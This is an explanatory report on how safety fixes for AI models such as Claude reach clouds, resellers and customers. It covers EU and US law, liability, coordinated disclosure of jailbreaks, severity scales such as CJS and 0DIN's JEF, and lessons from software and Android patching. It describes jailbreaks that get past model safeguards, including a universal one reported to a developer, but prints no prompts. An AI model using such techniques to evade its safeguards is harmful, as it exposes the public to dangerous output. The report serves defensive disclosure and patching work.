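Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories set measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on a model's capabilities, according to an excerpt in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. These tiers apply to the model, not to the route through which it is sold. The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.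 Anthropic would have up to 15 days to report the first user's injury if the model had contributed to it.

But that period begins only when Anthropic learns what happened. Anthropic normally can't read conversations on Bedrock, so it might not hear about the injury until the user complained publicly. The deadline also applies to the report, not the repair, so Anthropic could meet it while the old snapshot was still producing dangerous dose recommendations.

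A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Adding Amazon's filters or the software company's system prompt takes far less than that, so neither company takes on Anthropic's duties by doing so.

The Act is stricter about *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that supplies such a system must immediately correct, withdraw or disable it if it breaks the rules. The company also needs a written agreement with its own suppliers on the information and technical help they will provide. If the software company's chatbot counted as high-risk, the company could use that agreement to demand prompt warnings and fixes. However, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas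 such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties would therefore not yet apply if the two accidents happened today.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to supply free security updates without delay from December 11, 2027, but it generally doesn't cover a hosted model that customers reach only through an API. It covers software products and the remote processing that the manufacturer designed for them. If the software company sold its chatbot as an installed app, the Act would cover the app, but Claude on Bedrock probably wouldn't be part of the product, because the software company didn't design it or have it designed.

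Downloaded models are a harder case. The Cyber Resilience Act clearly covers a commercial program that includes a model and the code to run it. Weights alone may not qualify as software, which the Act defines as computer code. The Act also exempts software that a developer gives away outside any commercial activity. Where the Act does apply, it concerns weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so it might cover a bypass of the safeguards but would not cover dangerous advice to an honest user.

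The injured users would probably get more help from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product even when people use it through a cloud, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety if the update was within its control. The software company would have difficulty avoiding liability because it controlled which snapshot its chatbot used. Anthropic might also be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it could argue that it had supplied the fix and that installing it was beyond its control. Companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person under the directive, so the caps in Anthropic's and Amazon's terms would affect only how the companies divide the cost among themselves.

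### What American law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework for "the large frontier developer's frontier models", in the wording quoted by METR. It makes no separate provision for versions that a cloud or reseller offers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the law is about catastrophes. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so harm that puts two people in hospital is far below the threshold.

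New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also puts the duty on the company that develops the model. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, but that deadline does not apply to fixing the problem.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop advanced models and have published safety policies, but those policies don't necessarily cover the models they sell for other companies. According to METR's excerpts, Amazon promises safeguards when "an Amazon frontier model" reaches a dangerous level of capability. Claude on Bedrock is Anthropic's model, so under that wording it would fall under Anthropic's policy, although Amazon runs it.

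The federal government has relied mostly on agreements. The commitments Anthropic made in June 2026 to get the export controls on Fable 5 lifted, as Steptoe described them, do not cover delivering a fix to each cloud. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not Amazon or Microsoft. An auditor hired under the accord could examine how Anthropic builds a classifier without seeing when Amazon installs it.

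Congress is considering several bills on advanced AI, but none is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help the two injured users if the final text treats bad advice as an action. For now, an injured American would rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law. A court would ask what a reasonable company in each position would have done, and there is little precedent for a chatbot provided by three companies.

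### Developer, operator or customer?

Making the developer responsible is simple because a model has one developer, however many companies sell it. The developer usually knows the most about the flaw, and it can negotiate with Amazon over how fast to install a classifier, which a small software company can't. If Anthropic had to pay for the first user's injury, it would have good reason to insist on a deadline shorter than 14 days.

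However, Anthropic had already released both fixes by day 10. Holding it liable for the next two weeks would make it pay for Amazon's delay, and holding it liable for the second injury would make it pay for a choice the software company made every day for 100 days. Such liability could also discourage candour, because announcing a repair gives every injured user evidence that the old version was defective. A developer might prefer to release the new snapshot without mentioning the flaw. With open weights the problem is worse, because the developer has no access to the copies at all.

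The argument for making the operator responsible is strongest on day 10. The classifier was ready, it would have protected customers who hadn't switched, and only Amazon could install it. Making the operator responsible would also cover customers whom nobody had warned. But Amazon would need to know how urgent the classifier was, and some delay is reasonable if Amazon uses it for testing, because a fix can cause new problems. In August 2025, a rewrite that Anthropic intended as a repair triggered the compiler fault in Claude.

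By day 100 Amazon had installed the classifier, and its only remaining option was to withdraw the old snapshot. That would have protected the second user, but it would also have cut off every other customer on that version, including hospitals that had tested it carefully and used it for something unrelated to doses. Amazon can't easily judge which uses are dangerous.

The software company could judge this because it knew that people were asking about medicines and could have tested the repaired snapshot on those questions. Courts have also held businesses responsible for what their chatbots tell people. CoSAI cites Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. This is sensible from the user's point of view, because the business that offers the chatbot is the only one the user can identify.

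But the software company stayed on a fixed version because developers and clouds advise customers to do so for live applications. If nobody told it about the doses, it had no particular reason to switch on day 0. Ten days is also a short time to test a new model for medical use. If the company had known there was a problem, it could have turned off questions about doses within an hour.

Responsibility should therefore move with the fix. Anthropic should answer for harm until it has given Amazon a working fix and explained how serious the flaw is. Amazon should answer for the classifier once it has had a reasonable time to test and install it. The software company should answer for staying on the old snapshot once it has received a clear warning and had time to test the new one or switch off the dangerous feature.

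Under this approach, Amazon is largely responsible for the first injury if the classifier could safely have gone live before day 10. The software company is responsible for the second if it received a warning. If it didn't, much of the responsibility lies with Anthropic, which knew about the flaw, and Amazon, which knew who was still using the snapshot.

The injured users shouldn't have to work out who caused the delay. They could claim against the software company, which could then recover a share from whichever supplier was responsible. Under the present terms it would usually recover little, because both suppliers have capped what they owe. The software company, probably the smallest of the three, would bear most of the cost even when it had done nothing wrong.

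## How are safety flaws reported and ranked when several companies are affected?

A company can't fix a flaw, or install someone else's fix, until it knows about the flaw. Conventional software has long had this problem because many companies build the same components into their products, and the person who finds a flaw may know of only one of those companies.

Security researchers report flaws that affect several companies through *coordinated disclosure*. The finder reports the flaw privately, either to the company that makes the software or to an independent coordinator. The coordinator works out which other companies have the same flaw and tells them. Everyone keeps the details secret for an agreed period, typically a few months, while the companies prepare fixes. The coordinator then publishes an advisory, often with a CVE number, a standard identifier that customers can look up. The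 CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

Keeping a flaw secret while companies fix it protects customers of the slower ones. Once one company releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack products that still have it. An update to a safety classifier reveals less because the classifier runs on the operator's servers, where attackers can't inspect it. For hosted models, the greater danger is that someone publishes the attack technique before every cloud, region and reseller has the fix.

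A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The same jailbreak may work on models from different developers, each of which has to build its own fix. Or it may work on one model that several companies sell, in which case the developer builds the fix and the cloud companies may have to install it. Most arrangements for reporting jailbreaks cover the case of different developers but make little provision for cloud companies.

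### One notice to seven companies

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is the clearest example of coordinated disclosure for AI models. Two researchers had each reported a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on models from most of the large developers. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought the number of affected services made an attack more likely. It published the notice on April 25, 2025, after contacting seven companies.

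| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 |
| X | April 8 | 17 |

X received its warning 33 days after the first five companies did, so it had about a third as long to prepare. CERT/CC did not explain the gap, but it may have learned only later that X's model, Grok, was affected. Whatever the reason, a late warning adds to the time the company then takes to build and install a fix.

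The notice has little information about the fixes. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to block the techniques, but it gave no dates. The only company statement it published was from DeepSeek, which called the reported technique a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its safeguards.

The text of the CERT/CC notice includes Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services, but the list of notified companies has no entry for Microsoft or for Amazon, which was selling Claude on Bedrock at the time. CERT/CC explains in the machine-readable edition that its notices mainly identify companies and "not specific products". A Bedrock customer could therefore learn that Claude was affected but not whether Bedrock had a fix.

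### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

Anthropic accepts reports of flaws through several channels with different rules. Its main bug bounty programme, on the reporting platform HackerOne, pays for reports of flaws in the company's code and infrastructure. In the programme's May 2026 rules, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them by email instead.

A separate programme covers jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a round launched in 2025 to test classifiers the company had not yet released for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

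The newest channel, which opened when Fable 5 returned in the summer of 2026, covers cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it much more open. Anyone can submit a report without a nondisclosure agreement and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. They can also tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

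Researchers most need permission to tell other companies about a jailbreak when it works on many models. It is unclear whether the agreements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks allow a researcher who has reported a technique to one company to warn the other. The same doubt would presumably apply to warning Amazon or Google Cloud that their copy of Claude was still vulnerable.

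Such agreements have a purpose, since a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions can do great harm if it becomes public before it is fixed. But that reason mostly disappears once every affected company has installed a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping harmful answers and full prompts secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after the fix. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers.

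Most other large developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting model problems. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and the company could have acted on the report without answering, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know whether anyone had read it.

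Google has defended its policy by saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers to collect reports through the product itself. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that produced it or track the report. A program that calls Gemini through a cloud does not have the button for marking answers as unsafe.

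Google is right that developers won't eliminate jailbreaks by fixing them one at a time. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. However, a developer can block a particular technique within weeks, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report on Fable 5. A private reporting channel would help developers make such fixes without hindering the longer-term research.

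Companies may also stay silent because they fear lawsuits. A written report shows that the developer knew about a danger, which could help an injured person prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this explanation but give no evidence that any developer has ignored a report for this reason. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, and so has a professional interest in outside testing. Still, FAR.AI's dealings with developers support part of the complaint. Gleave's contacts at the companies listened, but they disputed how serious the findings were and decided for themselves when to fix the flaws.

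### What a report has to contain

A flaw that exists on only some routes can go unfixed if the report leaves out key details. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI*, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, how the reporter had reached it and where the reporter was. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to an open text box.

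Suppose a developer fixes a jailbreak on its own API on March 1, and on March 10 a researcher finds that it still works on a cloud-operated route. If the researcher's report names only the model, the developer's staff will probably test the jailbreak on their own API, see that the classifier blocks it and close the report as already fixed. Neither the developer nor the cloud company then learns that the fix has not reached the cloud route.

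People give up on longer forms. Forms in the 12 systems ranged from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Researchers wanted to finish quickly, while the companies receiving the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Adding fields for the route and the region would take little work and prevent the mistake in the example.

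Recipients of flaw reports don't share them with other organisations by default, although eight of the 12 systems have some way of coordinating with them. If a jailbreak works on many models, the finder has to fill in a different form for each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

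Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. The reporter answers at least six questions, plus any others that are relevant, then chooses which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive the report. The tool produces it in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The tool was still a demonstration when it came out in July 2026, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it.

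One of its connections is to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. Once a report arrives there, CERT/CC staff can check whether other products have the same weakness and contact their makers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also contact integrators, the companies that build someone else's model into their products. This could fill the gap that the 2025 notice left, if CERT/CC notifies each cloud as a separate company and asks for the date of its fix.

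### Who should run a shared centre?

FLARE-AI grew out of an earlier proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The proposal included standard flaw reports, protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and shared infrastructure for coordinating the response. This infrastructure included a Disclosure Coordination Center, and the team was discussing a pilot with possible partners, according to Myers in *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*.

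Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take in reports all year, judge their severity by one standard and notify every affected developer at the same time. It would set a limited period of secrecy, pay researchers from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish how long each model took to fix. For a model sold through several clouds, the organisation would have to collect a fix date from each operator. If Anthropic repaired its own API in 2 days and a cloud took 16, a single published figure of 2 days would hide the cloud's delay.

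*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* recommends that the US government take the main role in handling jailbreak reports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the paper on June 26, 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency would run a permanent process for these reports. Their staff would reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models across the industry, judge the severity and share the results within the government. They would also decide when the public could learn about the jailbreak, and meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

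A government process would have more power to make a slow company act, as Fable 5's withdrawal showed. It would also be better placed than a developer to test the same model on several clouds, because it has no commercial interest in the result. But some researchers, particularly outside the United States, may hesitate to give a working jailbreak to an intelligence agency. An independent centre would instead depend on the developers for money and cooperation.

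It is uncertain whether CAISI will get the role CNAS proposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter that covers vulnerability disclosure, noted reports that CAISI had been left out of Gold Eagle, a coordination initiative the White House launched on July 14.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, to let the government test the new safeguards, and to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that a June executive order had created. It did not make a similar promise to each cloud's customers.

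### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers receive more reports than they can treat as emergencies, so they need a way to rank them, and cloud companies need to know how urgently to install each fix. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

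To find the level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- *Capability gain:* how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? Help that speeds up experts scores highest.
- *Breadth:* on how many kinds of attack does the same technique work? A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponisation:* how much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
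- *Discoverability:* how easily can an attacker find the technique? A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, scores zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples, which include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

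Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon or because an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another, but they can't lower it. This prevents a developer from explaining away an inconvenient score, but not from giving low scores on the four questions in the first place.

Capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak would have zero gain today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and assessors may have to lower the level of an unrepaired jailbreak as ordinary tools become able to do the same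 thing.

By the same reasoning, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably have scored near the bottom, since weaker models did the same work in Anthropic's tests. Such a low score might have prevented the outage, though the government could have disagreed about which models and tools to compare. The scale also suits the company that drafted it. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will struggle to win trust, and would prefer that an industry body owned it. The newsletter's author favours AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities from the security organisation OWASP, and discloses being one of its founding members.

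Resilient Cyber also criticises the draft for leaving out how the affected model is deployed. CVSS, the standard severity score for ordinary software flaws, has been in use for about two decades, and the US cybersecurity agency recently stopped basing federal repair requirements on it. A score for a flaw in general can't reflect where a particular organisation has installed the software or what an attacker could reach through it. Likewise, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. If one cloud's customers mostly run such agents, a late fix there could do more harm than a late fix elsewhere, even at the same CJS level.

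Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe class of jailbreak immediately after confirming the severity. An example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has set no deadline for finishing the protections and no response times for less serious jailbreaks. There is also no deadline for Amazon, Google or Microsoft to install a fix, although all three are helping to write the severity scale.

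Anthropic is more specific about flaws it finds in other companies' software. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, Anthropic aims for disclosure within 7 days and may allow another 7 if the maintainer is working on a fix, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. In late November 2026 Anthropic still described the CJS scale as an early draft, and no revision seems to have appeared.

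### Counting the models a jailbreak affects

0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, has a score that takes account of how many companies have the problem. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula as

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested developers whose models are affected, and BM is the share of tested models affected. RT is the share of tested subjects on which the jailbreak works, and FD is the average quality of the forbidden answers, from 0 to 1. 0DIN caps the count at 5 developers and 31 models. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that separate modules for different kinds of harm each grade the answers from 0 to 100, and these grades feed into the final score.

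Suppose a jailbreak works on models from 2 of 5 developers, on 6 of 20 models and on 3 of 4 subjects, and that the answers average 70% for quality. The score is

10 × (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 5.8

If the same jailbreak worked on only one model from one developer, BV would fall to 0.20 and BM to 0.05, and the score would be about 4.9. The score would be the same whether the model was vulnerable on all six sales routes or only on the slowest, because 0DIN's formula defines a vendor as a company that develops models. Claude on Bedrock and Claude on Anthropic's own API therefore count as one vendor.

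Old snapshots could raise the score slightly. If a cloud still sells a vulnerable snapshot that the developer has retired, an assessor could count it as another affected model. With 31 models in the test, that adds 10 × 0.15 × 1/31, or about 0.05 points out of 10. One more affected developer, out of the 5 in the test, adds 0.5 points.

The table compares the two scales with the four factors that CNAS recommends.

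| What the assessor considers | CJS draft | 0DIN's score | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the answers | Gain over existing tools | Detail and accuracy | Harm, and whether the capability is already available |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it works in long agent tasks | No | No | Yes |
| How easily others can get the technique | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of developers affected | No | Yes | No |
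| Number of routes affected | No | No | No |
| Time until a fix arrives | Only as a reason to raise the level | No | No |

The two scales can disagree completely. 0DIN gives a score of 9.7 to a technique that works on every tested model and subject with answers of 90% quality. The same technique is CJS-0 if it only produces attack code that free tools already supply. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many developers to warn, because only it measures spread, and the CJS level is more useful for deciding how quickly they need to act. A cloud company couldn't learn from either one that it is the last to install a fix.

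A jailbreak can become more dangerous on a slow route after the developer has fixed it elsewhere. Suppose a researcher reports one privately, so its discoverability score is zero. Anthropic installs a new classifier on its own API, and the researcher publishes the technique on an agreed date. If a cloud is still two weeks away from installing the classifier, attackers there have full instructions for a working jailbreak. The discoverability score has risen from the minimum to the maximum, but nobody is required to recalculate the level.

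Coordinated disclosure of software flaws avoids this by setting the publication date with all the affected companies. Under the rules for Fable 5 jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, the researcher needs only Anthropic's agreement on the date. Anthropic could protect customers on the slower routes by refusing to agree until every cloud has confirmed that its fix works.

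## Which software patching practices would shorten the delay?

The software industry has developed several practices for fixes that pass through many companies, such as withholding the details of a flaw until every affected company has a fix. Researchers have measured how long such fixes take on millions of computers and phones, which is much firmer evidence than the few AI model incidents with known dates.

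### How quickly people install patches

Many people leave a patch uninstalled for weeks. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) used five years of records from Symantec's security products to follow 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Adobe Reader and Word, on 8.4 million computers. For each flaw, they tracked how the number of computers with vulnerable versions fell. It took a median of 45 days for half of the vulnerable computers to get the patch, and 18 days among computers belonging to security analysts.

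The software makers were not the main cause of the delay, since patching began within a week before or after the flaw became public for 77% of the flaws. Attack code often appeared before most users had installed the patch, with a median of at most 14% of vulnerable computers patched by then. Chrome, which updated itself, was the only program whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable computers for more than nine in ten groups of flaws.

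Eighty of the flaws were in code that two programs shared, much as two clouds share one model. The patches for the two programs came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days. In 69 of these cases the programs were Firefox and Thunderbird, both from Mozilla, so having one company in charge doesn't guarantee that both patches come out together.

An old copy of a program can also undo the benefit of patching. Nappa and colleagues describe how attackers could reach someone with an up-to-date Flash plugin through an old copy of Flash inside another program, Adobe Air. A company has a similar problem if it moves its main chatbot to a repaired snapshot but forgets an internal tool that still calls the old one.

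Patching speed also depends heavily on who runs the server. Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read a web server's protected memory. According to SecurityWeek, a study found that all but five of the 100 most popular websites had the patch within 24 hours, and all of the top 500 had it within 48. Among the top million, patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure. In an experiment covering 150,000 hosts, operators whom the researchers warned directly were nearly 50% more likely to patch.

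Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the staff to act as quickly as the most popular websites did. Small hosts and customers on old snapshots are more like the 3%, and a direct warning would probably persuade some of them to act. The company that operates a route can see which customers still call a flawed snapshot, so it knows whom to warn.

### How a fix reaches an Android phone

Android is the closest parallel to a model sold through several clouds, because Google writes the shared code but other companies make and sell most of the phones. The table shows the usual path of an Android security fix and the nearest equivalent for a model on a cloud-operated route.

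| Who acts | What they do | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Repairs the shared code and lists the flaws in a monthly bulletin | The developer builds a new classifier or snapshot |
| Chip makers | Release updates for their own chips | The cloud company adapts the fix to its chips and serving software |
| Phone makers | Work out which phones are affected, add the fix to their own versions of Android and test it | The cloud company tests the fix and installs it in each region |
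| Mobile carriers | Test and approve the update for phones on their networks | A product maker or reseller adopts the fix |
| Phone owners | Install the update | The customer switches, if the fix is a new snapshot |

*Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's bulletins with 1,953 update announcements from four US carriers. Phone makers and carriers added a median delay of 24 days. Owners then took a median of 11 days to install the update, based on when phones visiting a social network first reported the new software. That second figure is probably too high, because people in the data logged in only about every six days. Fixes for more severe flaws generally didn't reach phones any sooner.

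*50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024), a study of 367,000 updates for 599 devices, found that the 24-day delay applies only to phones that get monthly updates. The delay was 41 days for phones with quarterly updates and 63 days for those with two updates a year. Part of the reason for these delays is the amount of work involved. Samsung, for example, has to prepare roughly 20,000 variations of each update for its different models, countries and carriers.

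Fixes take even longer when they start outside Google. *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traced fixes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, from Linux and the chip maker Qualcomm to more than 20 phone models. Nearly half reached the phones 200 days or more after they were first made public, and between 10% and 30% took at least a year.

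One cause was that companies further along the chain didn't know which repairs mattered for security. Linux programmers fixed a flaw now called CVE-2019-2215 on February 1, 2018, and Google copied the repair into its Android code five days later, but nobody had marked it as serious. In March, a routine merge of all Google's changes brought the repair into Qualcomm's Android 9 code, so Samsung's Galaxy S8 got it when the phone later moved to that version. S8 phones on Android 8 stayed vulnerable because Qualcomm was choosing repairs for that version one at a time and didn't know to choose this one. Google listed the flaw in its bulletin only in October 2019, after its security researchers had recognised the danger.

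A cloud company that automatically takes every update from a model's developer would get a safety fix even if it wasn't labelled as one. A company that selects updates individually needs the developer to tell it which are urgent, so it may take longer to install a fix if the developer repairs the flaw quietly to avoid bad publicity.

Android patching has improved. *The Android patch ecosystem* (Schlabs and Lell, 2020) found that all major phone makers seemed to apply patches more regularly than in 2018. In January 2024, Microsoft found that 61 of the 100 most common Android models in its device management service had an update available that was no more than a month old. But large differences remain between phone makers, device types and regions, according to *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 567,000 updates up to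 2024.

### A date that shows which fixes are installed

Every Android phone displays a *security patch level*, a date that shows which security fixes it has. According to Android's March 2026 bulletin, "Security patch levels of 2026-03-05 or later address all of these issues" (Android, 2026). An owner can check for the fixes by comparing two dates, without understanding the flaws.

Each Android security bulletin has two patch levels. The one ending in 01 covers Android's shared components, while the one ending in 05 also covers chips and other device-specific parts. Acar and colleagues found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically use the 01 level, which is faster to reach, and Google uses the 05 level.

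Other companies can use the date to insist on patches. Employers that use Microsoft's management service can block phones below a minimum patch level from their systems. Google can also use the date to pressure phone makers. In 2022, phones were still vulnerable months after the chip designer Arm released a patch for its graphics driver. Google's Android team responded that phone makers would have to take the patch to meet future patch-level requirements, according to Dark Reading's *'Patch Lag' Leaves Millions of Android Devices Vulnerable*.

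But the patch level is only the phone maker's claim. To check such claims, the security firm SRLabs built an app, SnoopSnitch, that searches a phone's software for traces of each patch. The firm found that phone makers differed widely in how completely they patched.

A cloud could show two patch dates for each model. The first would cover classifiers and serving software, which the operator can update, and the second would also cover the weights. A customer on an old snapshot might see a recent first date and a much older second one. A bank could refuse to send requests to any endpoint whose first date was more than 30 days behind the developer's.

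### Parts that can be updated separately

Google has twice reorganised Android so that updates can pass more easily through the chain of companies that handle them. Project Treble separated Android's own code from the code that chip makers write, so that a phone maker could change one without reworking the other. Jones and colleagues found that updates reached Treble phones an average of 7 days sooner than they reached other phones, but still took 19 days. Phone makers and carriers still had to prepare and approve each update.

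Project Mainline lets Google send updates for some parts of Android directly to phones through its app store's services, without waiting for the phone maker or carrier. By 2024 it covered 25 components. Fixes to other parts still have to go through the whole update chain.

Because a safety classifier is already separate from the model's weights, Anthropic could publish each new one as a signed file that Bedrock installs automatically, and Amazon could stop the installation if something went wrong. Anthropic would not need access to Amazon's servers or to customers' conversations. The companies may already do something like this, but they haven't publicly described how new classifiers get to Bedrock.

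### Deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to release a fix, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker meets the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero generally publishes the details at once, though it may grant a 14-day extension.

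Before Google Project Zero introduced deadlines for fixing flaws, many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, software makers had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before the deadline, according to the team's own page (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). One company responded 40% faster over seven years. Other pressures on software makers also grew over that time, so the deadlines probably don't explain all of the improvement.

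The 90 days cover only the first company in the chain. Another wait follows, when the supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product haven't yet included it. Willis (2025), who works on Project Zero, calls this the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025. It now publishes the supplier's name, the affected product and the deadline, but no technical details, within about a week of reporting a flaw. Phone makers can then ask their suppliers about the fix before it is ready.

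The trial hasn't yet shown that early notice speeds up the later steps. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 fixed flaws from that year. Only 11 had a date for when a fix first protected a user's device, and in all 11 cases it was the day of the fix. Those 11 flaws were in products such as Windows and VirtualBox, which users mostly get straight from the maker. The date was "Unknown" for the other 46, many of them in phone components. Six more flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products.

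A similar deadline for models would work better if it counted as met only when every route had the fix. The developer could have one deadline for building the fix, and each cloud could have a shorter one for installing it. A public list with one row for each route would show which company was late.

US government agencies have binding deadlines. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced its older patching rules with a directive that sets deadlines according to four questions:

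- Is the system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can attackers automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give them total control of the system, or only partial control?

When a flaw is the worst case on all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Agencies must follow these timelines from December 7, 2026.

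FedRAMP (2026), which authorises cloud services for government use, will revoke the certification of any service that still isn't following its new patching rules after March 7, 2027. That is a stronger incentive than agencies had under CISA's 2021 rules. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, those rules carried no penalty for missing a deadline. FedRAMP also lets a cloud company reduce the danger first, for example by making the flaw unreachable from the internet, and finish the repair later.

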